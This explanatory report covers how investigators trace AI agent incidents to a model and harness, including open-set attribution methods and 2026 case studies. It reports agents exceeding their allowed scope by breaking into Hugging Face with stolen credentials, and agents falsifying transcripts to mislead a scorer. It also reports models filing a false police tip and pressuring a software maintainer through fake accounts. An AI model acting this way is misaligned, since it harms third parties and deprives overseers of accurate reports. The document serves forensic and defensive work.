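# Identifying the AI system behind an incident when the true source may not be among the known candidates

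## What does it mean to trace an incident to an AI system?

Attribution means identifying the AI system that produced a given output, such as a text or an image, or took a given action. Many AI systems now act as agents. In an agent, a trained model chooses a step, such as opening a web page or running a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. When an agent does damage, someone has to identify the system before anyone can switch it off, repair it or warn its other users. This is difficult partly because "the AI system" can mean several different things, and partly because an investigator can compare the evidence only with systems that somebody has thought to list.

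### Four answers to one question

In an invented case, a wholesaler of machine parts runs a server through which customers place and change orders. One night an unknown agent sends the server 9,000 requests in two hours, finds a function that lacks a permission check, and cancels several hundred open orders. Unknown to the wholesaler, a price-comparison firm had set the agent to collect prices. The firm was using free software for running agents, which sent prompts over the internet to the June version of Alder, a language model that its developer hosts and rents out.

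The question "which system was it?" has at least four correct answers here. The model family is Alder, a product line with many members. The exact model version is the June one, a fixed set of weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds). The harness is the free program, which gives the model its tools and instructions and runs the actions it selects. The deployment is the running combination of that model, that harness and an operator, here the price-comparison firm.

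Identifying one of these does not identify the others. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as needing a loop of reasoning and acting, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and controls that do not rely on the model following instructions. It does not need any particular model, so how much a harness reveals about the model varies from product to product. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for programming work. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI each depend on their own maker's models, so an investigator who recognises one of them has a good lead on the model family. OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent can each run more than a hundred models from many companies, so recognising one of them reveals almost nothing about the model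 family.

Gemini CLI's routing software picks a Gemini variant for each request, so one session may contain the work of several variants. When a user of the harness Pi logs in with a Claude subscription, Pi identifies itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code and copies the opening words of Claude Code's instructions and the spelling of its tool names. An investigator who relied on that label would identify the correct model family but mistake the harness for Claude Code.

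Even when an investigator knows the model's family, it is easy to get the version wrong, because providers often sell a changing series of models under one name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates a family identifier, which denotes a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which denotes one unchanging model. All nine providers it examined offer dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. The conventions can also change within one company. According to Anthropic's documentation, the undated names of its older models move to the latest snapshot, while from the 4.6 generation onward an undated name refers to one fixed model. A wholesaler reading a server log will probably misread such names, since even specialists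 can. *Silent Updates* gives "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of a moving name, which the documentation describes as a common misconception.

Even a dated model name may not identify everything that shapes behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of a marker that OpenAI attaches to its responses to identify the configuration behind them. They found that none of the six model names they studied over two months, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to refer to a single configuration. A configuration includes hardware, serving software, filters and standing instructions as well as weights, so a changed marker does not prove that the model changed. But it does mean that the June version of Alder may respond somewhat differently when queried in August than it did on the night of the incident.

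### Who holds which evidence

The wholesaler has the agent's requests, the network addresses they came from, the customer accounts the agent used, any text it sent, and the timing of this activity. The provider, meaning the company that hosts the model but may not have trained it, logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call to the model. It does not see what the harness does with the output. The price-comparison firm has the instructions, the tools and whatever records its harness keeps, but not the model's weights.

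*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split an observability gap. The wholesaler can see the harm but can't tell which account is behind it, while the provider has the account on file but no reason to single it out from the many other sessions that night. (The paper uses "agent attribution" more narrowly than this report does, to mean finding the operator.) Hugging Face faced this gap after an autonomous agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions and suggested a type of harness, but said the language model was "still not known".

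How confidently each party can explain an incident depends on its access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has the weights and training data and reaches a high-confidence explanation. The firm has logs and prompts and reaches a medium-confidence one, while an outside regulator has only the outputs and reaches a low-confidence one. The case starts with the assistant already known and asks why it misbehaved, so the regulator's task is easier than it would be in the wholesaler's case.

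Tracing gets harder with time. The full text the model was given when it chose an action is usually lost after the request unless somebody logged it. The weights last much longer, but outsiders cannot access them. In the financial case, the regulator learns partway through the investigation that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a piece of behaviour to the version and configuration that produced it. Without one, a regulator testing the current Alder may be testing a different system from the one that cancelled the orders.

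### The list of candidates

Suppose the wholesaler hires an investigator who has no access to any provider's logs. The investigator can still compare the agent's behaviour with that of a set of known systems, called the reference set. Enrolment means adding a system to this set by collecting examples of its output or behaviour. A fingerprint is a pattern in those examples that helps distinguish the system from others.

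Much of the research on such comparisons assumes that the true source is on the list. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a study of artificial face images, states the assumption formally. It defines closed-set attribution as a function that maps every image to a member of a set of known image generators, so "none of these" is not a possible result. If the investigator has enrolled twelve models and Alder is not one of them, a closed-set method will still return one of the twelve, say a model called Birch. It may even give Birch a score of 95%. Where the method divides its probability among the twelve, that score means only that Birch fits much better than the other eleven.

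Open-set attribution allows the answer that the source is none of the known candidates. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) describes a version in which everything from a generator outside the training examples belongs to a single "unknown" class. Alder is then an outside source, meaning a true source that is not in the reference set. The right response to its traces is rejection, which means declining to name any listed system. Naming Birch instead is a false acceptance.

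A method can name the wrong system through false acceptance or by mistaking one listed system for another. The misattribution rate counts both errors as a share of all the times the method names a system. Suppose that, of 100 incidents, 80 come from listed systems and 20 from outside sources. Among the 80, the method names the right system 72 times, names a wrong one 3 times and rejects 5. Among the 20, it rejects 15 and names a listed system 5 times. The false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The method names a system 80 times in all, 8 of them wrongly, so the misattribution rate is 10%. The wholesaler would want a report to give both rates.

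If an investigation names the wrong system, Birch's provider may suspend an innocent customer or restrict the model for everybody, while the price-comparison firm's agent keeps cancelling orders elsewhere. An investigation can also name the right system but blame the wrong part of it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how operators might retrain a model when the fault lay in corrupted notes that the agent had stored and reread. The retrained model would still be using the same notes.

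### Why the source may be missing

Some systems are unavailable to investigators because nobody outside the developer has used them. For example, OpenAI's technical report traces the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to a research model that existed only inside the company, so no outsider could have enrolled it as a candidate.

New versions cause a more routine kind of gap. A reference set describes the systems that existed when it was compiled, and for agents it goes out of date when either the model or the harness changes. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of websites that infer a visiting agent's model from its clicks and other actions on the page, describes its classifier as quick to update and needing few resources once labelled recordings of a new pairing of model and harness are available. Each pairing counts separately, so twenty models in ten harnesses make two hundred pairings,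 and a new release of any model adds ten more.

The possible sources also include fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained further for their own purposes. Open-weight models are especially open to this because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen family, told Fortune (2026) that it had released more than 460 Qwen models and that others had made over 300,000 derivatives. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face's own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. At that rate, a complete list would lack well over a thousand Qwen derivatives a week later. A list of published models would also miss any fine-tune that a company keeps to itself.

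A private fine-tune also shows that a source's model family can be on the candidate list when the exact model is not. *DNA* (2026), a method for tracing images, first decides whether an image comes from any known family or none. If it finds a family, it must then pick an exact model from that family's listed members. An image from an unlisted variant can therefore be matched to the right family and then attributed to the wrong model in it, whereas an investigator who named only the family would be correct. The paper acknowledges that unlisted variants are a harder problem and leaves them outside its main scope.

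When operators self-host, running open-weight models on their own machines, there is no provider log, so Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing scheme. Self-hosted agents are not rare. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that exposed Ollama, a program for running models locally, to the public internet. Nearly half advertised the ability to call tools, so they could serve as the core of an agent. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. But most of the machines ran models from a few popular families, so a good candidate list may well include a close match for a self-hosted model even when its operator is untraceable. The model is more likely to be missing if the investigator drew up the list from the big commercial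 services.

That last mistake is the least technical of the reasons. People list the systems they have heard of, so if Alder sells mainly in another country, the wholesaler's investigator may not think of it.

### Searching a list and testing a suspect

So far the investigator has been asking which of several candidates produced the requests, but sometimes the question is whether one particular system did. For example, if an anonymous tip names the price-comparison firm and the firm confirms that it uses Alder, the investigator will want to know whether Alder's June version produced them.

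Statisticians treat this kind of question as a hypothesis test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses one for a related problem, checking whether a hosted model has changed since an earlier date. If θ₀ is the model's weights at that date and θ₁ is its weights now, the null hypothesis is θ₀ = θ₁ and the alternative is θ₀ ≠ θ₁. The test can err by reporting a change that did not happen or by missing one that did. For the wholesaler, the null hypothesis is "Alder June produced these requests", the alternative is "something else did", and the possible errors are wrongly clearing Alder and wrongly blaming it. The wholesaler's test is harder to run because someone checking a hosted model can choose what to ask it, whereas the investigator has only what the agent sent that night.

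Testing a single suspected system has the advantage of not requiring a complete list of AI systems, but it does require some idea of how often other systems would pass the same test. Those other systems include Alder's May version and every private fine-tune of Alder, which are the most likely to pass because they resemble the suspected system. An error rate measured only against Alder's well-known competitors would therefore be too low.

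The advantage also disappears if the investigator has no particular suspect and tests every system in turn. Suppose an innocent system has a 2% chance of passing. That risk is tolerable when the investigator tests one suspect identified by a tip. But if the investigator tests fifty innocent systems and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A match found this way is much weaker evidence, so anyone given a name needs to know how many other systems the investigator tested.

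## How was the source found in recent incidents?

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had no suspect to test when it disclosed the July 2026 intrusion. Its security team had stopped an autonomous agent inside its production systems. Four days later, the company learned whose agent it was from the operator, which had been investigating what looked like a separate problem.

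### What Hugging Face could see

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its own AI agents had read the log and, within hours, reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. The company also knew that a malicious dataset had exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets, letting the intruder run code on a Hugging Face machine. From there, the intruder collected more credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

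None of this identified the model. Hugging Face thought the harness looked like one built for security research, which was a good guess because the agents were taking a test of hacking skills. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one that somebody had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight one without restrictions. In both cases, the attacker would have been using a model available to outsiders. The actual source was a developer testing its own models with the safeguards turned down. An investigator who gave one possibility 60% and the other 40% would have ruled out the true source from the start, because the two add up to 100%.

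Network addresses would have led investigators to another victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The agents had taken control of that customer's application and ran the intrusion from it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they sent later commands indirectly, by leaving them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and a script on the compromised machines fetched them every five seconds.

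The Modal customer's application did hold useful evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the technical timeline that Hugging Face published later in July. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from the application. With these and their own records, they recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which they could match to shell commands and to submissions to ExploitGym, a test that scores AI agents on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym.

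In hindsight those are strong clues, because they narrow the field to organisations that were running ExploitGym that week. They don't directly identify the operator, since ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running this evaluation. The timeline is also not an independent check on who was responsible, because Hugging Face published it after OpenAI had come forward, and OpenAI contributed to it.

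Outsiders could also see part of the evidence. The agents had stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, and HiddenLayer, a security company, found two of these open to anonymous visitors. Hugging Face also uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a service for sharing and scanning suspicious files. Outsiders could therefore study the agents' tools, but the records that established the source were inside the two companies.

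### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data. It did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it a day earlier, based on a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

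On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment. Agents in an evaluation were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but the investigation led to Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages and that they had exploited to reach the internet. The investigation then led to an account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing stolen credentials and attack tools.

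On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion. It also said it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

The matching credentials are the weakest of the three matches, because several thieves can hold the same stolen credential and the agents had found some of theirs in a public dataset. OpenAI therefore wrote that these credentials made it "possible" that both companies were looking at one incident. The Organization 1 account is somewhat better evidence, although its login details had also leaked publicly, so other intruders could have used it. The hostname is the most specific match because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research.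 Together with OpenAI's records of what its agents did, the three matches make another culprit very unlikely.

Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source by matching their records. Hugging Face knew which credentials an attacker had taken, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had taken, so neither could have made the link alone. The link did not depend on comparing the intruder's behaviour with that of known models.

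Finding the source took seven days from the end of the intrusion on 13 July. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI now has a system that monitors models' written reasoning, and estimates that it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

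### Two models in one log

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that the source was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises to the prototype. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had smaller parts. One checked that some leaked Hugging Face credentials worked and created a repository. Another reproduced an exploit on a different Hugging Face machine, and two more read rows from restricted datasets. The intrusion therefore involved at least two models, and a method that attributed the whole log to one model would have been wrong about some of the actions.

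A reference set of public models would have contained only the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran without the safeguards and standing instructions that OpenAI applies to that version, so examples collected from it might have matched them poorly. The set would not have included the prototype, and waiting for its release would not have helped, because OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July and locked away its weights. If a closed-set method had matched the prototype's actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, the investigator would still have contacted the right company.

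The account of how the two models divided the work comes mainly from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to one another. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

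The investigators also found falsified passages, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The falsification is probably too limited to change the overall picture of who attacked Hugging Face, but it could matter to someone trying to establish which agent ran a particular command.

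The agents' motive also remained unclear after the source was found. Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while METR's investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. So an investigator who had used the theft of answers as a clue to the source might have identified the right operator with a partly mistaken theory.

### The activity in May

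OpenAI's agents had been using Hugging Face without permission since at least May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 13 May needed a missing file, searched Hugging Face's website, and tried to get the file with a user's publicly exposed access token. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a small application on Hugging Face to relay their web traffic. OpenAI says the 26 May activity belonged to an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion.

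In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, reported further findings. According to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), the agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. Experts who reviewed the data thought the activity looked like reconnaissance, and researchers said it appeared to go beyond what OpenAI's report had described. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, writes that OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face after reviewing the findings, and that neither OpenAI nor the researchers have found direct evidence linking the probing to the July attack. Cross also describes the agents as "already inside" Hugging Face's systems on 13 May, which seems too strong because the details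 in both articles concern user accounts and uploaded files.

The May and July agents had the same operator but probably not the same model. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and this seems to be the prototype that led the July attack. If so, it cannot have been behind the May activity. An investigator who attributed both sets of traces to one system would then have identified the company correctly but not the model.

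Outsiders also found traces of OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. The agents had used the wiki as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). The operator again confirmed the source, but this time only after outsiders had published their findings. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this.

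### An attacker's exposed files

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a model and a harness by reading an attacker's files. The attacker, a Chinese speaker using the names knaithe and KnYuan, was directing an agent through the messaging app Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the entire workspace to the internet. The researchers could then read configuration files, access keys, lists of targets and the agent's session logs.

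The configuration and logs showed that the harness was Hermes Agent, an open-source program, and that it called DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. In one session, dated 7 May, the agent searched for vulnerable servers, judged the first product a poor target and moved on to another. This is very direct evidence, because the configuration shows which model the harness called and the logs show what the agent did with it. However, Unit 42 gives the model only as "DeepSeek", without specifying the version.

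The same files could have misled a hasty reader, because the attacker had also installed three other AI coding programs: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The Claude Code history had only ten entries, which were model checks, connectivity tests and one request to install software. The attacker had given Codex full access to folders of attack code, but Unit 42 could not verify what it had done because the attacker had turned off the storage of its responses. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had separately disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

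The attacker had tried to avoid this kind of exposure by routing Claude Code and Codex traffic through a third-party proxy and turning off Claude Code's attribution header. These precautions didn't help once the agent had published the home directory.

DeepSeek was the main AI system in the campaign, but it did not cause the confirmed damage. Its autonomous attacks in the recovered session all failed. The data thefts from three organisations and the commands run on 11 other systems came from attacks that Unit 42 classes as manual. A theft victim who read that DeepSeek was "behind the campaign" would wrongly conclude that it had stolen their data.

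IT Brew dates Unit 42's report to 30 July, twelve weeks after the recovered session, so the identification took at most that long. Any reasonable reference set of public models would have included DeepSeek.

### When the tester already knows the model

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers Claude's actions on real websites during the company's own testing and work. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

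Haiku 4.5 is a public model, so a good reference set would have contained it. But that would have helped only if somebody had been looking for a source, and it took two months to notice that there had been an incident. The police had little reason to look, since they had only a single tip that had already been marked as spam.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed sooner. It began a routine cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another lab had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. Two of the 19 events it had identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved the other lab's models. That lab appears to be Anthropic. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during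 a July test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

The institute was running the models itself, so it had a short and complete list of candidates, which hardly any outside investigator has. The maintainer of the software project had only the submitted code and some fake accounts presented as real people's. Because the institute knew the source, it could also replay the scenario. When it did, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. An investigator who replays an incident on a newer version of the right model may therefore see different behaviour and wrongly rule that model out.

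### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

There was plenty of public evidence: a GitHub account, the proposed code, the agent's reply and the post itself. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February that the agent seemed to be running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents. One sign was a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which fits the crustacean theme of OpenClaw and its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. This is weak evidence alone, because anyone can add those emoji to a profile. Even knowing for certain that the agent ran on OpenClaw would not identify the model, since OpenClaw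 can run models from several companies.

According to the AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page, nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so there is no way to tell whether a reference set of public models would have contained the source. Unlike in the other cases, no company came forward with matching records and nobody obtained the agent's configuration files. Anyone trying to name the model could use only what the agent had written and done in public.

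These incidents can't reliably show how often the source is found, or how often it is missing from public lists. Each became known because a company disclosed it or because somebody noticed it and wrote about it. They would not include a case where an agent passed for a person, or where its operator never checked its records.

| Incident | Who named the source | Main evidence | Time taken | In a reference set of public models? |
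|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Matching credentials, staging account and server hostname | 7 days after the intrusion ended | GPT-5.6 Sol yes, in another configuration; the prototype no |
| Hermes Agent campaign, reported July 2026 | Unit 42 | The attacker's exposed configuration files and session logs | At most 12 weeks after the recovered session | Yes |
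| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's review of its own models' actions | About 2 months | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | The institute | It was running the models itself | 9 days from the start of the test to notifying OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol yes; Claude Mythos 5 uncertain |
| Matplotlib blog post, February 2026 | Nobody for the model; Willison tentatively for the harness | Public profile and behaviour | Harness within days; model not identified | Unknown |

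## How can an identification method answer "none of these"?

Anyone trying to identify the model behind the matplotlib post from its public traces would probably start with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples from each system in the reference set. An ordinary classifier is a closed-set method, so it always picks one of those systems, even when the true source isn't among them. It needs an extra step to answer "none of these", and researchers have been proposing versions of that step for more than a decade.

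### Why an ordinary classifier always gives a name

Suppose an investigator has enrolled three models, Birch, Cedar and Elm. For each new trace, the classifier computes one score per model, and a higher score means a better fit. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … )

If Birch, Cedar and Elm score 4, 1 and 0, raising e (about 2.718) to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 94% for Birch, 5% for Cedar and 2% for Elm. The probabilities always add up to 100% (apart from rounding), so none is left for a model outside the list. If the trace actually came from Alder, which isn't listed, and produced the same scores, the investigator would still see a 94% probability for Birch.

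Softmax also discards information that might have helped, because its output depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 still produce 94%, 5% and 2%, even though all three models now fit far worse.

Methods without softmax can have the same problem. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models behind attacks on decoy servers, partly from the wording of text the agents write there. Its classifier compares this text with a template for each known model and returns the nearest template. Some template is always the nearest, so this step always names a known model.

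One method for identifying harnesses works by elimination. Each test of the agent's behaviour, such as how long it waits for a slow command, rules out the harnesses that don't fit. If the tests rule out every harness on the list, the answer is "none of these". But if an unlisted harness happens to share a listed one's time limits and other behaviour, the tests won't rule out the listed one.

### Open-space risk

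Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues named the general problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). A classifier divides up the whole space of possible inputs, including regions where nobody has collected any examples. In their illustration, a classifier has learned a boundary that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", including a raccoon, however far the input lies from any real dog.

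They call the danger open-space risk and offer this as one way to measure it:

R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from any known example, and S is a large region containing both O and the examples. The risk is therefore the fraction of the labelled region that lies in O.

For instance, suppose Birch's recorded pauses between actions last from 3 to 6 seconds, and the classifier attributes any pause between 3 and 60 seconds to Birch. That range spans 57 seconds, 54 of which contain no Birch examples, so the open-space risk is 54/57, or 95%. If the classifier attributes only pauses between 3 and 8 seconds to Birch, the risk falls to 2/5, or 40%.

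Scheirer and colleagues reduced the risk by adding a second boundary on the far side of the dogs, so the label covered only the slab between the two boundaries instead of half the space. Their classifier is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods also try to limit how far a label extends. The formula's weakness is that it measures how much space a label covers, but not how likely cases are to fall there. A large empty region does no harm if no real system produces traces in it.

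### Ways to add a "none" answer

The simplest method is to answer "none of these" when the highest probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the investigator would accept the name Birch at 94% but reject a best match of only 60%. The right threshold depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed identification. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes this method as still the default in the field.

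The method relies on unfamiliar inputs spreading their probability thinly over the list. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs do. It can also reject a trace that does come from the list. If the investigator has enrolled two nearly identical versions of Birch, a trace from one of them might get scores of 4, 4 and 0, which softmax turns into 50%, 50% and 1%. The threshold rejects the trace, although it plainly came from one of the two. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider this a basic confusion: the probability shows how hard it is to choose between listed labels, which is different from whether any of them is right. ("Out-of-distribution" is the usual term for inputs from outside the data a classifier was trained on.)

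*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) puts the threshold on the highest raw score instead. This avoids both problems in the examples above. The method can now distinguish a top score of 4 from a top score of −6, and two equally good matches no longer lower each other's scores.

#### Distance and likelihood

A distance method compares the trace with each listed system's average fingerprint and rejects the trace if even the nearest average is too far away. The distance must allow for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose Birch pauses for 4.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and makes 10 clicks per task, with a standard deviation of 4. A new trace has an average pause of 6.5 seconds and 12 clicks. The pause is four standard deviations from Birch's average and the clicks only half of one, so the squared distance is 4² + 0.5², or 16.25, and nearly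 all of it comes from the pause.

This is a simple case of the Mahalanobis distance, whose general form is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). Here x is the trace's list of features, μ is the system's average and Σ describes how the features vary, including how they rise and fall together. In a neural network, the features are usually the values in the layer just before the final scores.

Likelihood methods estimate how often each listed system would produce a trace like this one. Say the figure is 1 in 10,000 for Birch, 1 in 100,000 for Cedar and practically zero for Elm. If the source must be one of these three and all were equally plausible beforehand, Birch has a 91% probability. But the trace would be very unusual for any of them, which is a reason to answer "none of these". When every system's features follow a bell curve with the same spread, the system with the highest likelihood is also the one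 at the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

Raw likelihoods can mislead, because any long and detailed trace is improbable under every system, including the one that produced it. Li and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models trained to estimate likelihoods sometimes assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. One response is to compare the trace's likelihood under each system with its likelihood under a general background model. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such a method among its baselines, a version of the Mahalanobis distance that accounts for how unusual the input is relative to the training data as a whole.

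#### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's own method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" entry to the list and calculates a score for it. Before any investigation, it takes the training examples that the network classified correctly, averages their scores within each class, and measures how far each example lies from its class average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to only the largest distances in each class, 20 per class in their main experiment. This type of curve comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. It gives the probability that a new distance is too large for the class.

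When a new input arrives, OpenMax lowers the scores of the ten or so best-matching classes according to how likely the input is to be an outlier for each. The total amount removed becomes the score for "unknown". Suppose the trace with scores of 4, 1 and 0 has a 90% chance of being an outlier for Birch, and for simplicity only Birch's score changes. Birch's score falls from 4 to 0.4, and the score for "unknown" becomes 3.6. Softmax over all four scores then gives "unknown" 88% and Birch 4%. If the chance of being an outlier were only 10%, Birch's score would fall to 3.6 and Birch would get 88%.

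OpenMax rejects an input when "unknown" is the most probable class or when the top class's probability falls below a threshold. In a test on 80,000 images, 30,000 of which belonged to no listed class or were artificial images designed to fool the network, it handled 3,450 more correctly than a probability threshold did. Bendale and Boult also found that it was unlikely to reject an unknown class that was a slight variant of a known one. This is a problem for attribution because an unlisted fine-tune of Birch is such a variant.

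An investigator could also train the classifier with an "other" category, using examples from other systems without having to name them. This helps with outside sources that resemble those examples. But, as Bendale and Boult point out, nobody can train on every possible unknown. A model released next month may resemble Birch more than any of the "other" examples.

### Measuring how well a method rejects

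Each of these methods scores how familiar a trace looks. AUROC is the chance that a random trace from a listed source looks more familiar than a random trace from an outside source, with ties counting as half. Suppose four listed traces score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and three outside traces score 7, 4 and 2. The listed trace scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

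An investigator has to pick one threshold, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable one exists. Many studies therefore also report the false acceptance rate at a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the listed traces. Suppose that 90 out of 100 listed traces look more familiar than every outside trace, and the other 10 look less familiar than every outside trace. The AUROC is high, at 0.90. A threshold that accepts only those 90 listed traces has a false acceptance rate of zero. But to accept 95, the investigator has to lower the threshold past all the outside traces, which raises the false acceptance rate to 100%.

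The two kinds of measure can also rank methods differently. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. OpenMax had a slightly better average AUROC than the highest-probability method (0.83 against 0.81), but a worse false positive rate, an error rate at one fixed setting (69% against 64%).

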